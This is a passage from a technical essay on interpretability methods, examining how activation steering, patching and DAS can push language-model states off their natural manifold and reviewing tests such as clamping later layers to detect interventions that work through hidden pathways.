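A set of states is closed under all such swaps only if it contains every combination of its coordinates' values. If the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every point between any two of its members, it must be a box with sides parallel to the axes. Othello doesn't allow every combination, because "mine" and "just flipped" never occur together.

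The proof shows that some swaps leave the disc, but not how many. If the states fill the disc evenly, a swap between two random states lands outside it about 9.5% of the time. If the states all lie on the rim, as they might for something cyclical like the days of the week, almost every swap leaves the manifold.

### How far common methods move a state

Grant and colleagues measured this divergence for three methods in Llama-based language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing states with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and DAS. They compared the resulting states with the natural ones they should have resembled, using the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud have to travel to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than in a baseline comparison between natural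 states.

Reconstructing the states with the autoencoder moved them even though the team didn't edit any features. A researcher who changes a feature and passes the reconstruction to later layers is therefore adding the edit to an existing error. However, the distance covers every dimension of a state, including any that later layers ignore, so Grant and colleagues don't take the result to show that the methods' findings are wrong.

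Steering can move a state much further. Shih and colleagues used vectors 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between the states for the correct and shuffled prompts. At that length, the vectors produced 54% of the gain from patching every later layer in Qwen and 82% in Llama. When the team shortened them to the typical length of that difference, the vectors produced only 0.7% and 1.7%.

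In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or the opposite effect, so the direction mattered. In Qwen, three other vectors, including one built for a different task, did slightly better than the intended one, while a random vector produced 17.5% of the gain.

The ratios of 77 and 26 may exaggerate how strange the steered states were. If the models mostly worked out the task after the layer where the team intervened, the correct and shuffled prompts would produce similar states at that layer. The ratios also don't measure how far the steered states were from natural states in general.

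Some interventions stay much closer to natural states. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), edits to the language model Gemma 3 kept each state's length within about 10% of the original and its cosine similarity to the original above 0.99. The high similarity is weak evidence that the edited states were natural, because natural states from different trials usually had similarities of at least 0.997, so the measure is insensitive to the differences between them. A control at the next token is more convincing. Patching there moved the state about as far but recovered none of the model's stated confidence, while patching at the token under study recovered 24.3%. General disruption would probably have affected the results at both tokens.

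The direction of an edit can matter as much as its size. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers steered a model's predictions from a normal distribution centred on 300 toward one centred on 700. By the time the centre reached 500, the distribution was much too wide, because the steering followed a straight line while the model's natural states lay along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar problem with questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Straight-line steering produced less natural outputs than steering along a curve fitted to the activations. In both studies, an edit could set the intended value and still produce a state unlike those that naturally have that value.

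### Steered states that match no prompt

In April 2026, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that a steered state almost surely matches no prompt. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens, so someone could number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. The states they produce are therefore countable too.
2. For any steered state and any rival prompt, the squared distance between the steered state and the prompt's state is an analytic function of the network's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero.
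3. The team constructed weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out "zero everywhere".
4. Each prompt therefore has zero probability of matching, and countably many zero probabilities still add up to zero.

The result holds for random steering vectors and for those built from average differences. A vector could be chosen to make the steered state match another prompt's state at one token, but the two states would almost surely differ at the next. For trained networks, the result relies on earlier work showing that ordinary training preserves the relevant property.

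This shows very little about whether steering is trustworthy, because the theorem doesn't measure distance. A number chosen at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, but there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Similarly, the theorem would apply to a steering vector a trillionth of the usual length, even though such a small change would be very unlikely to mislead anyone. The theorem also ignores rounding in real computers. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

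Their experiments are more informative. They steered three small language models to change whether the models refused requests or what personality they showed. At each position, they searched the whole vocabulary for the token whose natural state was closest to a given state. This recovered the original prompt when the states were unsteered. With steered states, no token was a close match even at the first position, and the nearest token was usually the original one. So the steered states seem to have been far from even the nearest natural state tested, as well as having no exact match, and they didn't resemble another prompt's states.

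The search covered only prompts of the same length. In a separate test with longer prompts, the team put up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour before a request. The examples eventually produced similar behaviour, but they moved the model's states further from the steered ones.

### Harmless changes, hidden pathways and dormant changes

A departure from the manifold is harmless if later layers ignore it. For one weight matrix W, they ignore a change v if Wv = 0, because then

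W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

Grant and colleagues extend this to any later computation ψ. A change v is harmless over a set of states if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every state x in the set.

Suppose the later layers use only the sign of an activation b. Lowering b from 3 to 1 may create a combination of activations that no input produces, but it can't affect the output. Subtracting 2 when b starts at 1 would make b negative, which could change the output, so a change that is harmless in one state may not be in another.

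Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. If v changes two inputs to a neuron and their effects cancel, the change can undermine a claim about either connection without affecting a claim about the neuron's output.

A hidden pathway is a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output when an intervention activates it. The dormant route that Makelov and colleagues described is an example. Interventions can also change which parts of a network perform a task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes backup heads, which are attention heads that take over a task when the components that normally perform it are disrupted.

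A dormant change has no effect in some contexts but alters the output in others. An edit that introduces one can therefore pass every test the researcher runs and still change the network's output in untested contexts.

### Three units, worked through

Grant and colleagues illustrate both problems with a small network. Its units use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0:

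u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network outputs class A if the sum of the three is positive and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states, here labelled P and Q for class A and R and S for class B. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds it to R and S to turn them into class A:

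| State | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Q, natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R, natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S, natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S after the edit | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edits change the output to A. In R the whole effect comes from u₃, which is a hidden pathway because it is silent in every natural state. The table shows that Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the edit works only by activating such a pathway is true only of R. The edited S leaves u₃ silent and activates u₁, giving exactly the same unit values as P, so any later layer that reads only these units will produce the same result for both. A state can therefore be off-manifold at one layer and still lead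 to a natural state at the next.

The edit to S is still not a clean test of how the network recognises class A. Unit u₁ exceeds its threshold only because h₄ is 0.5, whereas h₄ is 0 in both natural A states.

Grant and colleagues also move each edited state to the nearest point in the convex hull of the natural A states. The hull contains all weighted averages of those states, which here means the line between P and Q. The effect disappears, which they take as confirmation that the divergence caused it.

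But both edited states land on the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are 0. The network therefore assigns the exact average of two class A states to class B. For the point tP + (1 − t)Q, with t between 0 and 1, the sum is

ReLU(0.5t − 0.25) + ReLU(0.5 − t),

which is zero only at t = 0.5. Every other point on the line gives class A, so the correction happened to move both states to the one point where it would remove the effect. The convex hull is a poor stand-in for the manifold because it includes averages that no input produces. Straight-line steering has the same problem when the natural states lie on a curve.

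A second version of the network adds a class C and a number c that depends on the context. The scores are now

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B: 0.25

C: u₃ + c − 1

and the highest score wins, with ties going to the earlier letter. The edited R scores 0.25 for A and c − 0.5 for C, so the output switches from A to C once c rises above 0.75. In all the natural states u₃ is 0, and C needs c to be above 1.25 to win. (Grant and colleagues give the natural threshold as 1, but at that point C scores only 0 and B scores 0.25.) A researcher who tested the edit only at c = 0 would find that it worked perfectly, while at c = 1 it would produce C in a context where no natural state does.

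### Is it still an intervention?

An off-manifold change is still an intervention on the vector. Woodward's four conditions restrict how the experimenter sets a variable, and none requires the new value to occur naturally. Adding the vector to R does cause the network to output A.

The high-level variable may not have a value in the new state. For example, an Othello disc standing on its edge is neither black nor white, and the rules don't specify which moves it allows. A linear probe would not reveal this, because it outputs whichever of "mine", "yours" and "empty" has the highest score, however strange the vector is.

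A more informative test is whether later steps use the edited value as the hypothesis predicts. Shih and colleagues trained language models to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. Part of the state was a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The team flipped this bit in the activations but left the written text unchanged. The model applied the next move to the flipped bit in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% after edits in random directions. When the team changed the next move, the answer changed to match, which would not have happened if the edit had simply pushed the model toward one answer.

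An edit may also change the mechanism that produces the output. Editing activations leaves the weights unchanged, but a high-level rule such as "if E6 is 'mine', E7 is illegal" only summarises what those weights do to natural states. If the edited state affects the output through different units, the rule may predict the output correctly without describing how the network normally computes it. The rule is then not invariant under that edit, and the result is not evidence of a world model, because a world model has to be something the network uses on ordinary inputs.

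Rejecting every unnatural state for this reason would be a mistake. If two parts of a network encode the same board, only an unnatural state in which they encode different boards can show which one the later layers use. Surgical interventions often create unnatural states because they often have to separate things that normally go together.

The flipped-bit experiment did this too, since the written text gave one value and the activations another. So did the mosaic patches that made a model answer that Eve's mother was Alice, and the edits that gave Othello-GPT boards no game can reach. In each case the hypothesis predicted a specific response to a situation the network had never encountered. A hidden pathway would have produced that response only by luck, but it could much more easily produce a simple flip from "no" to "yes". The prediction should therefore be more specific when the state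 is less natural.

### Unnatural stimulation of the brain

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they stimulate or silence neurons. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, compare these scientists to a Martian who studies a clock and can move any atom in it. Moving the atoms of a cogwheel relative to one another would reveal little about how the clock works. The Martian should instead turn the whole wheel, which keeps its atoms in the same arrangement but changes its position relative to the rest of the clock.

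In the brain, this means keeping the chosen neurons within the patterns they normally produce while breaking their usual relationship to other neurons, so that the state of the brain as a whole is unnatural. The rule would allow an edit to Othello-GPT that makes the board encoded at the last token conflict with the earlier moves, provided that the encoded board looks like one the network produces.

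Even crude stimulation can come close to this when similar neurons are grouped together. In one area of a monkey's visual cortex, neurons that respond to the same direction of motion form clusters. Researchers used an electrode to raise the activity of a whole cluster at once, and showed that the area affects how monkeys perceive motion.

Jazayeri and Afraz argue that a successful off-manifold intervention can reveal more than a successful on-manifold one. Strong stimulation of the primary visual cortex creates unnatural activity, and people report an unfamiliar flash of light. Animals still orient reflexively in response. This suggests that the orienting response doesn't depend on the details of natural activity that the stimulation failed to reproduce.

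This argument applies less well to directions that researchers find by optimisation. DAS searches for directions that produce the predicted output, whereas nobody searched through millions of stimulation patterns for one that made the animal orient. DAS is therefore more likely to find a hidden pathway, and its success is weaker evidence about which details are irrelevant.

Some off-manifold results would have been misleading on their own. When researchers stimulated single colour-sensitive cells in people's eyes, the people reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. Jazayeri and Afraz point out that if researchers had begun studying colour vision with this experiment, they might have missed the basic principle that it depends on three types of cell. They therefore think off-manifold stimulation is most useful once researchers understand the natural patterns.

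The timing of activity can also be unnatural. Jazayeri and Afraz treat each moment as having its own manifold, and *Decodability, sensitivity, and criticality measured through single-neuron perturbations* suggests a similar distinction between "on-dynamics" and "off-dynamics" changes. When researchers cooled a region of a songbird's brain, the song slowed but kept its overall structure. This clearly showed that the region controls the song's speed, because only the pace of the activity was unnatural, while the pattern at each moment remained natural. A network's layers are comparable to these moments, because a state that is natural after the sixth layer may be unnatural after the third.

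*Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* defends unnatural stimulation by comparing it to the artificial images and sounds that laboratories have always used. The comparison seems only partly right, because an artificial image still enters through the eye and the brain computes its own response to it, as a network does after an environment edit. Direct stimulation bypasses that processing. The same review urges caution in concluding that a region is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

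Brain stimulation usually seems to produce unnatural neural states. *Perceptography unveils the causal contribution of inferior temporal cortex to visual perception* used altered pictures to depict what monkeys saw when researchers stimulated about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. An image classifier classified only 3 of the 20 pictures as natural. This is indirect evidence about the neural state, since the classifier was applied to the pictures and not the neural activity. *Measurement, manipulation and modeling of brain-wide neural population dynamics* describes keeping stimulation within natural activity patterns as an emerging challenge.

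A null result is especially hard to interpret when the stimulation is off-manifold. In one experiment, silencing a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain had no effect on the selectivity of the activity that prepares a movement, because the other side could compensate. Silencing both sides strongly disrupted that selectivity. Jazayeri and Afraz count off-manifold null results among the least informative, while a null result from a natural pattern at least suggests that those neurons don't control the behaviour on their own.

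The same caution applies if a large steering vector for "mine" on E6 leaves E7's score unchanged. The network may not use the encoded square, but the vector may also have produced a state in which E6 has no definite contents, or the network may have used another copy of the board. A null result would be more informative if the edit were smaller and kept the activations within their natural range, especially if the researcher changed every known copy of E6 together.

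## Detecting and preventing off-manifold effects

A positive result can be as hard to interpret as a null one. If steering E6 toward "mine" lowers the score of E7, the later layers may have applied the rules of Othello to the new disc, or the edit may have activated a hidden pathway that also lowers the score. Researchers have proposed several warning signs, such as a large distance between the edited state and natural ones. But testing a warning sign requires edits that are known to work through such pathways, and nobody knows which edits do so in an ordinary network.

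### Planting hidden pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by building hidden pathways into working language models. They used GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. In the gender task, the model chooses "he" or "she" after text such as "The king from Paris said that". In the agreement task, it chooses "is" or "are" after text such as "The keys near the cabinet".

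Each planted unit sits in a later layer than the one the researcher edits, and computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b),

where x is the input to the unit's layer, u is a fixed direction and b is a threshold. Liu and Chen ran all the test prompts, found the largest value of u · x, and set b slightly above it. If the largest value is 6 and the threshold is 6.5, the unit outputs 0 on every prompt, so the model's answers stay the same. An edit that raises u · x to 7.5 makes the unit output 1, which changes the scores of the possible answers. Some of the units push toward the answer that their direction normally goes with, which makes an edit look successful.

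The planted pathways were of four kinds:

1. Silent: new units act directly on the answer.
2. Hijacked: the extra signal goes into one existing neuron.
3. Distributed: the signal is spread over 64 existing neurons.
4. In-range: the signal is spread over 128 existing neurons, and each stays within its natural range.

The first three make individual units take unusual values. In the fourth, only the combination of values is unusual.

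Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, some of which had no planted pathways. The interventions included full patches, steering with average differences, and DAS. When there was a planted pathway, they computed the output with the pathway on and off. If an edit produced the intended answer only with the pathway on, they counted it as a wrong-mechanism success.

### Why distance was a poor warning sign

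Liu and Chen scored each warning sign by its AUROC, the probability that the sign is stronger for a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than for a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural state and the distance to a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states both scored between 0.21 and 0.46. A score of 0.21 means that the genuine success was the more distant of the pair 79% of the time. A researcher who trusted the edits closest to natural states would therefore have favoured the wrong ones.

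Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can let a small, ordinary-looking edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. This seems plausible, but a researcher can't just reverse the rule and distrust the closest edits. On the agreement task, scores on the same two measures ranged from 0.20 in Qwen to 0.62 in the larger Pythia model.

Distance to the nearest natural state was more useful when applied to all the edits, including those that failed to produce the intended answer. It scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying edits in which the planted pathway supplied most of the preference for the chosen answer. It did not help identify them among the successful edits, which are the ones researchers mostly draw conclusions from.

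### Clamping the later layers

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the edit:

1. Run natural prompts that lead to each answer, and record the normal range of every neuron in the later MLP layers. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Make the edit and note which answer the model prefers, and by how much.
3. Repeat the edit, but force each later neuron to stay within its normal range for that answer.
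4. Measure how much of the preference disappears.

The result is

score = (preference after the edit − preference with clamping) / typical preference on natural prompts,

with negative values counted as 0. Suppose an edit makes "she" beat "he" by 4 points, clamping reduces the lead to 1, and the typical lead on natural prompts is 3. The score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, so the edit owed a full natural lead to activity outside the normal range. A change that later layers ignore scores 0, however far it moves the state.

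In a stricter version, the researcher first moves each later layer's activations to the nearest point on a flat surface fitted to 30 similar natural states, then clamps them. This can remove an unusual combination of values even if each value is normal. The ranges below cover all four models:

| AUROC among successful edits | Gender, first three kinds | Gender, in-range | Agreement, first three kinds | Agreement, in-range |
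|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state | 0.21–0.44 | 0.25–0.46 | 0.22–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–0.94 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.63–0.94 |
| Moving to the surface, then clamping | 0.82–0.93 | 0.48–0.85 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.75–0.90 |

Clamping worked well when the pathway was visible in single units. Measuring how unusual the later activity was, without clamping it, scored between 0.57 and 0.94 on the same pathways. It makes sense that clamping did better, because unusual activity matters only if the decision depends on it.

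In-range pathways remain a problem. The stricter version did much better on the Pythia models, but no method reliably beat chance for in-range pathways on Qwen's gender task.

Even the good scores should be discounted somewhat. Liu and Chen decided which successes were wrong by switching the planted units off, and for silent pathways, clamping is almost the same operation. They therefore call the first three kinds a sanity check and the in-range kind the real test. The scores are also averages over configurations. When the team pooled all the interventions for GPT-2's gender task, clamping scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on the first three kinds. Rerunning one configuration on different hardware lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and cut the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

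The test would be easy to adapt to Othello-GPT. The researcher would edit E6 to make E7 illegal, then clamp neurons in later layers to the activation ranges they have in real positions where E7 is illegal. If the edit lowers E7's score and clamping raises it again, the drop depended on activity that such positions don't normally produce.

Clamping is itself an intervention, though, and its effects on later components may make the edit seem more or less dependent on unusual activity than it is. Liu and Chen also clamped only MLP neurons at the last token, so their test would miss a pathway that runs through attention or another token.

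### How often DAS took the planted route

DAS often used the planted pathways when it was trained on a model that contained them. This table gives the share of its successes in which the pathway supplied more than half of the preference for the chosen answer. The ranges cover the first three kinds of pathway:

| Model | Gender | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
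| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS used in-range pathways less often, in 6 to 38% of its successes. Liu and Chen attribute GPT-2's low figures on the agreement task to the strength of the model's own signal on that task.

Directions learned on a clean model sometimes worked through the planted pathways too. Liu and Chen trained DAS before planting any pathways, then applied the directions it learned at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength. On the gender task, the first three kinds of pathway still dominated 31 to 77% of the successes. DAS can't have learned to use these pathways, because they did not exist during training. More likely, the stronger edits pushed the state past the thresholds.

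In another test, the team prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal. DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26% of gender prompts with the first three kinds of pathway, and planted pathways dominated at least 76% of those successes in every model. From the success rate alone, an experimenter might have concluded that the model stored a second copy of the gender information in the remaining directions.

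Liu and Chen planted these shortcuts and chose their strength, so the figures show how DAS behaves when a convenient shortcut exists but don't measure how common such shortcuts are. An edit that passed a planted unit's threshold by one standard deviation of the natural variation changed the difference between the answers' scores by about 3. A weaker shortcut might have attracted DAS less often.

### Looking for natural hidden pathways

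Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways, counting an edit as suspicious if it scored above 1. For full patches, average differences and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successful edits were suspicious in any model or task, including a third task about people like Mary and John.

They then searched harder for suspicious successes by barring DAS from the obvious directions. When they excluded only one main direction and the ordinary DAS direction in the larger Pythia model, DAS succeeded 2,232 times, and none of the successes was suspicious. The genuine signal may extend into the remaining directions.

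Qwen was the exception, with 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task suspicious after the same exclusions. All of these came from last-token edits that pushed normally active neurons outside their usual ranges. The edited states were also 2.5 to 7 times further from the fitted natural surface than full patches at the same place. So distance from that surface would have been a useful warning here, although it failed on the planted pathways.

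Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows which route the model used. The low rates elsewhere don't show that such cases are rare there. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold identified 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes for the first three kinds but at most 2.6% for in-range pathways, so natural in-range pathways could be common without this test finding them.

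### Moving along a curve

Researchers can also try to prevent the problem by keeping the edited state close to natural ones. One way is the curved steering mentioned in the previous section, which *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* proposed in May 2026. The team used the language model Llama 3.1 8B, and the procedure for the weekday questions is as follows:

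1. Record the activations for many questions and reduce them to 64 dimensions.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one point per day.
3. Fit a smooth closed curve through the seven points in calendar order.
4. To steer from Monday to Thursday, replace the state with successive points along the curve.

If s(u) is the point on the curve at position u, the two ways of steering between states h₀ = s(u₀) and h₁ = s(u₁) are

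straight line: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curve: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁),

with t going from 0 to 1.

If the days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 2.69 apart along the circle but 1.95 apart in a straight line. The midpoint of that line is 0.22 from the centre, so it is far from every day, including Tuesday and Wednesday. In the experiment, steering in a straight line often made the model's top answer jump from the starting day to the target day, while steering along the curve moved it through the days in order.

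The team also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities and compared distances between pairs of answers. The first column gives the correlation between distance along the activation curve and distance along the output curve. The second uses straight-line distance between the activations instead:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
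| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Some of this agreement is built in, because both curves pass through the same answers in the same order. If each curve spaced the days evenly, the correlation would be 1 however different the curves were otherwise. The steering results are better evidence. For weekdays, the outputs' distance from the natural output curve, added up along each path, was 0.34 with curved steering and 0.93 with straight lines. Across the four tasks, outputs strayed 2.8 times as far on average with straight lines.

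They also searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural output curve. The resulting paths fit the activation curve better than straight lines did. For weekdays, R² was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line, but for ages it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24. A path can therefore produce natural outputs without following the fitted activation curve very closely.

### A car in a valley

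The same study tested a network that predicts video frames from Mountain Car, a simple simulation in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The network turns each frame into 64 numbers, combines them with the driver's action and its memory of earlier frames, and generates the next frame. The team fitted a curve through the network's average states for different car positions and steered from a position near the bottom of the valley to one near the hilltop goal.

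Along the curve, the car in the predicted frames moved smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, it became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end point. The distance correlation was 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 along the straight line.

The low figure arises because the curve bends back on itself, so the states for a car at the left wall and a car at the goal are neighbours, although the positions are at opposite ends. The high figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team calculated the position probabilities from the distances between the 64 numbers and the average state for each position, rather than from the network's predicted frames. Both curves therefore come from the same activations, and some agreement between them was to be expected.

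The predicted frames are more convincing because the network generated them itself. They show that the later part of the network uses the edited position. They are weaker evidence of a learned world model, because a weighted sum of pixels could probably locate the car in the input frame. Velocity would be a harder test, since a single frame doesn't show it.

### Steering a probability distribution

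Whether a state counts as natural depends on which inputs the researcher compares it with. *The Shape of Beliefs* (February 2026), for example, tested Llama 3.2 on long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so its activations had to carry information about both the mean and the spread.

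As described earlier, straight-line edits to the mean also widened the spread. The team then fitted a curve through the states for distributions with different means and a standard deviation of 100. Steering along this curve moved the mean while keeping the standard deviation much closer to 100. A third method, which combined many probes for neighbouring means, also preserved the spread, but only for means between 300 and 500.

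In another experiment, the team changed the numbers instead of the activations. The first 1,000 came from a distribution centred on 300 and the rest from one centred on 700. The model responded reasonably to the change. Its mean soon moved to 700, but its predictions became much wider and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again.

So a wide distribution is unusual for a steady list but normal just after a change. The straight-line edit still failed to change the mean alone. But the team fitted the curve only to steady lists, so the state the edit produced may be closer to natural states than the curve suggests. Comparing the steered states with those recorded just after a change would show whether it is.

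### Repairing a state after the edit

A curve requires the researcher to know what varies along it. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training a second network on one billion activations that a language model produced while reading web pages. It is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. During training, the team mixes each real state z with random noise ε,

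z_t = (1 − t)z + tε,

and the second network learns which way to move z_t to remove the noise.

The researcher repairs a steered state by mixing it with an equal weight of noise and using the second network to remove the noise in 20 small steps. The result should keep the broad content of the edit while losing details that real states don't have. More noise allows a larger correction but preserves less of the edit.

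The repair made steered text more fluent for the same amount of steering. In one example, a steered model repeated a phrase about "the determination of the method", but with the repair it wrote a more varied sentence about testing methods. The repair helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical state.

Luo and colleagues also used the second network to generate states from pure noise, and describe them as nearly indistinguishable from real ones. That seems a little generous, because in both models they tested, the generated states were more than twice as far from real states as two sets of real states were from each other. They measured this with the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of states, and got 0.53 versus 0.22 for Llama 1B and 5.93 versus 2.60 for Llama 8B.

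Better text doesn't make the edit a better causal test, because the repair changes the state in ways the researcher did not choose. It could turn E6 back to "yours" or change E5 too, so the researcher would have to measure completeness and selectivity again. The second network also repairs each token separately, so it can't detect that a last token copied from another game conflicts with the earlier moves.

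Luo and colleagues suggest that the second network could also flag unusual states, because it should be worse at removing noise from them. They haven't tested this, and Liu and Chen's results are a reason for caution. Such a flag would be another measure of how unusual the edited state is, and wouldn't show what the later layers do with it.

### Penalties during the search

When researchers learn an edit by optimisation, they can penalise unnatural states during the search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* does this with the counterfactual latent loss. If a patch should produce a state with E6 as "mine" and E5 unchanged, the researcher collects natural states with those values and averages them to get a target, c. For a patched state h, the loss is

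½|h − c|² − ½ cos(h, c),

where cos is the cosine similarity. The researcher multiplies this by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary DAS loss.

In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight brought the patched states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. On artificial data, the team also tried a version that replaces the ordinary loss and compares only the directions assigned to the variables. It reduced the distance between patched and natural states from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of training.

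However, the target may itself be unnatural. The three-unit network from the previous section assigns the average of its two natural class A states to class B, so the loss would pull patched states toward a point with the wrong output. The same problem arises if the natural states lie around a circle, because their average is at the centre, where there are no natural states. According to the study, a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

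Liu and Chen apply their penalty to the later layers instead. They take the natural activity for the intended answer and add to the DAS loss

5 × (average relative distance of later MLP activity from that natural activity).

They tested this on GPT-2, editing the second layer and planting pathways two layers later. On the gender task, with the first three kinds of pathway, the share of successful edits that worked mainly through planted pathways fell from 98.5–100% to 4.5–4.7%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so most edits still worked, but mainly through the model's own route.

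This is the most encouraging result on prevention, but it depends on DAS having a genuine pathway to find. When the team barred DAS from the main genuine directions, the penalty lowered the success rate, for instance from 66% to 17% with hijacked pathways, but planted pathways still dominated 92 to 100% of the remaining successes. The unrestricted runs also don't show whether the penalty works against in-range pathways, because DAS did not use those even without it. Liu and Chen haven't tried the penalty on the larger models.

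### What staying natural costs

A fitted curve depends on assumptions about the variable. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that the weekday curve needs labelled averages, an order for the days and a decision about whether the ends join. The curve also doesn't describe states away from it. A curve would be awkward to fit for E6, because "mine", "yours" and "empty" have no natural order.

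An alternative method learns coordinates in which two states are far apart if they lead to very different output probabilities. The researcher supplies a list of possible answers but doesn't label each question or choose an order. This method produced more natural outputs than the earlier ones for weekdays and months, but not for letters and ages. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the new method replaces all 4,096 numbers in a state, while the curve-based method changes only 64 dimensions. The weekday data also contained only 49 distinct facts, each in 21 wordings.

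Using outputs to build the edit also makes its success weaker evidence, for the same reason as with an optimised steering vector.

For behaviours such as power-seeking, there may be no obvious sequence of values. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) fit a curved surface to examples with and without the behaviour and steer within it. On artificial data, the advantage over straight-line steering grew with the curvature. They also report that distances in language models' activations differ from straight-line distances, but they measure the two in different coordinate systems, so a mismatch could partly reflect a difference in scale.

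Keeping every state natural would also rule out tests such as the mosaic patches and the unreachable Othello boards. A repair network trained only on real games might turn an unreachable board into the nearest reachable one, which would undo the edit. To check that a direction has no effect on later layers, a researcher may also need to push the state further along it than any input does.

An edit can mislead even when it produces an ordinary state. Suppose most natural states with "mine" on E6 come from late in the game, when E7 is more likely to be occupied. Moving toward their average could lower E7's score because the new state represents E7 as occupied, even if the network ignores the disc on E6. Every later neuron might stay within its normal range, so the clamping test would not detect the problem. The researcher would have to check what the new state encodes about E7.

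## Deciding what a result supports

Suppose an edit to E6 passes all these checks and the score of E7 falls as predicted. What the researcher can conclude depends on how strong a claim they want to make. The table lists four claims in order of strength, and each needs the evidence shown as well as the evidence for the weaker claims above it:

| Claim | Interventions needed | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
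| **Presence:** the activations carry the information | None, because a probe is enough | New inputs; an untrained network; a probe too simple to compute the answer itself |
| **Control:** changing this state can change the output as predicted | Patching or steering | Other vectors of the same length; several ways of setting the same value; outputs that should stay the same |
| **Use:** the network relies on this state on natural inputs | Patches between closely matched runs, or steering at natural strength; removing the information; the two-by-two design that crosses environment edits with patches | Side effects on other variables; the clamping test; backup copies |
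| **General use:** the same state serves many tasks | One edit, fixed in advance, followed by different tasks | Tasks that played no part in finding the edit; answers that fit together; tasks that should not depend on the state |

Evidence of use is enough to support the claim that a system has a world model, as defined at the start. General use is closer to what people expect of a map, which can help someone plan a route and estimate a distance.

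A model can encode a state without using it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) calls a representation "inert" in a given context if, for example, a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it there. A representation is "deployable" if it plays a causal role in the response, and "flexibly deployable" if it does so in contexts other than the one that produced it. The open-weight models in the study struggled to use what they had learned from a prompt, even when their activations encoded it.

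A model may fail a new task only because nothing in the prompt led it to use a state it had. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), a model has to infer how fruits are arranged on a graph and then use the arrangement for a different task. According to the title, a few worked examples can get models to do this.

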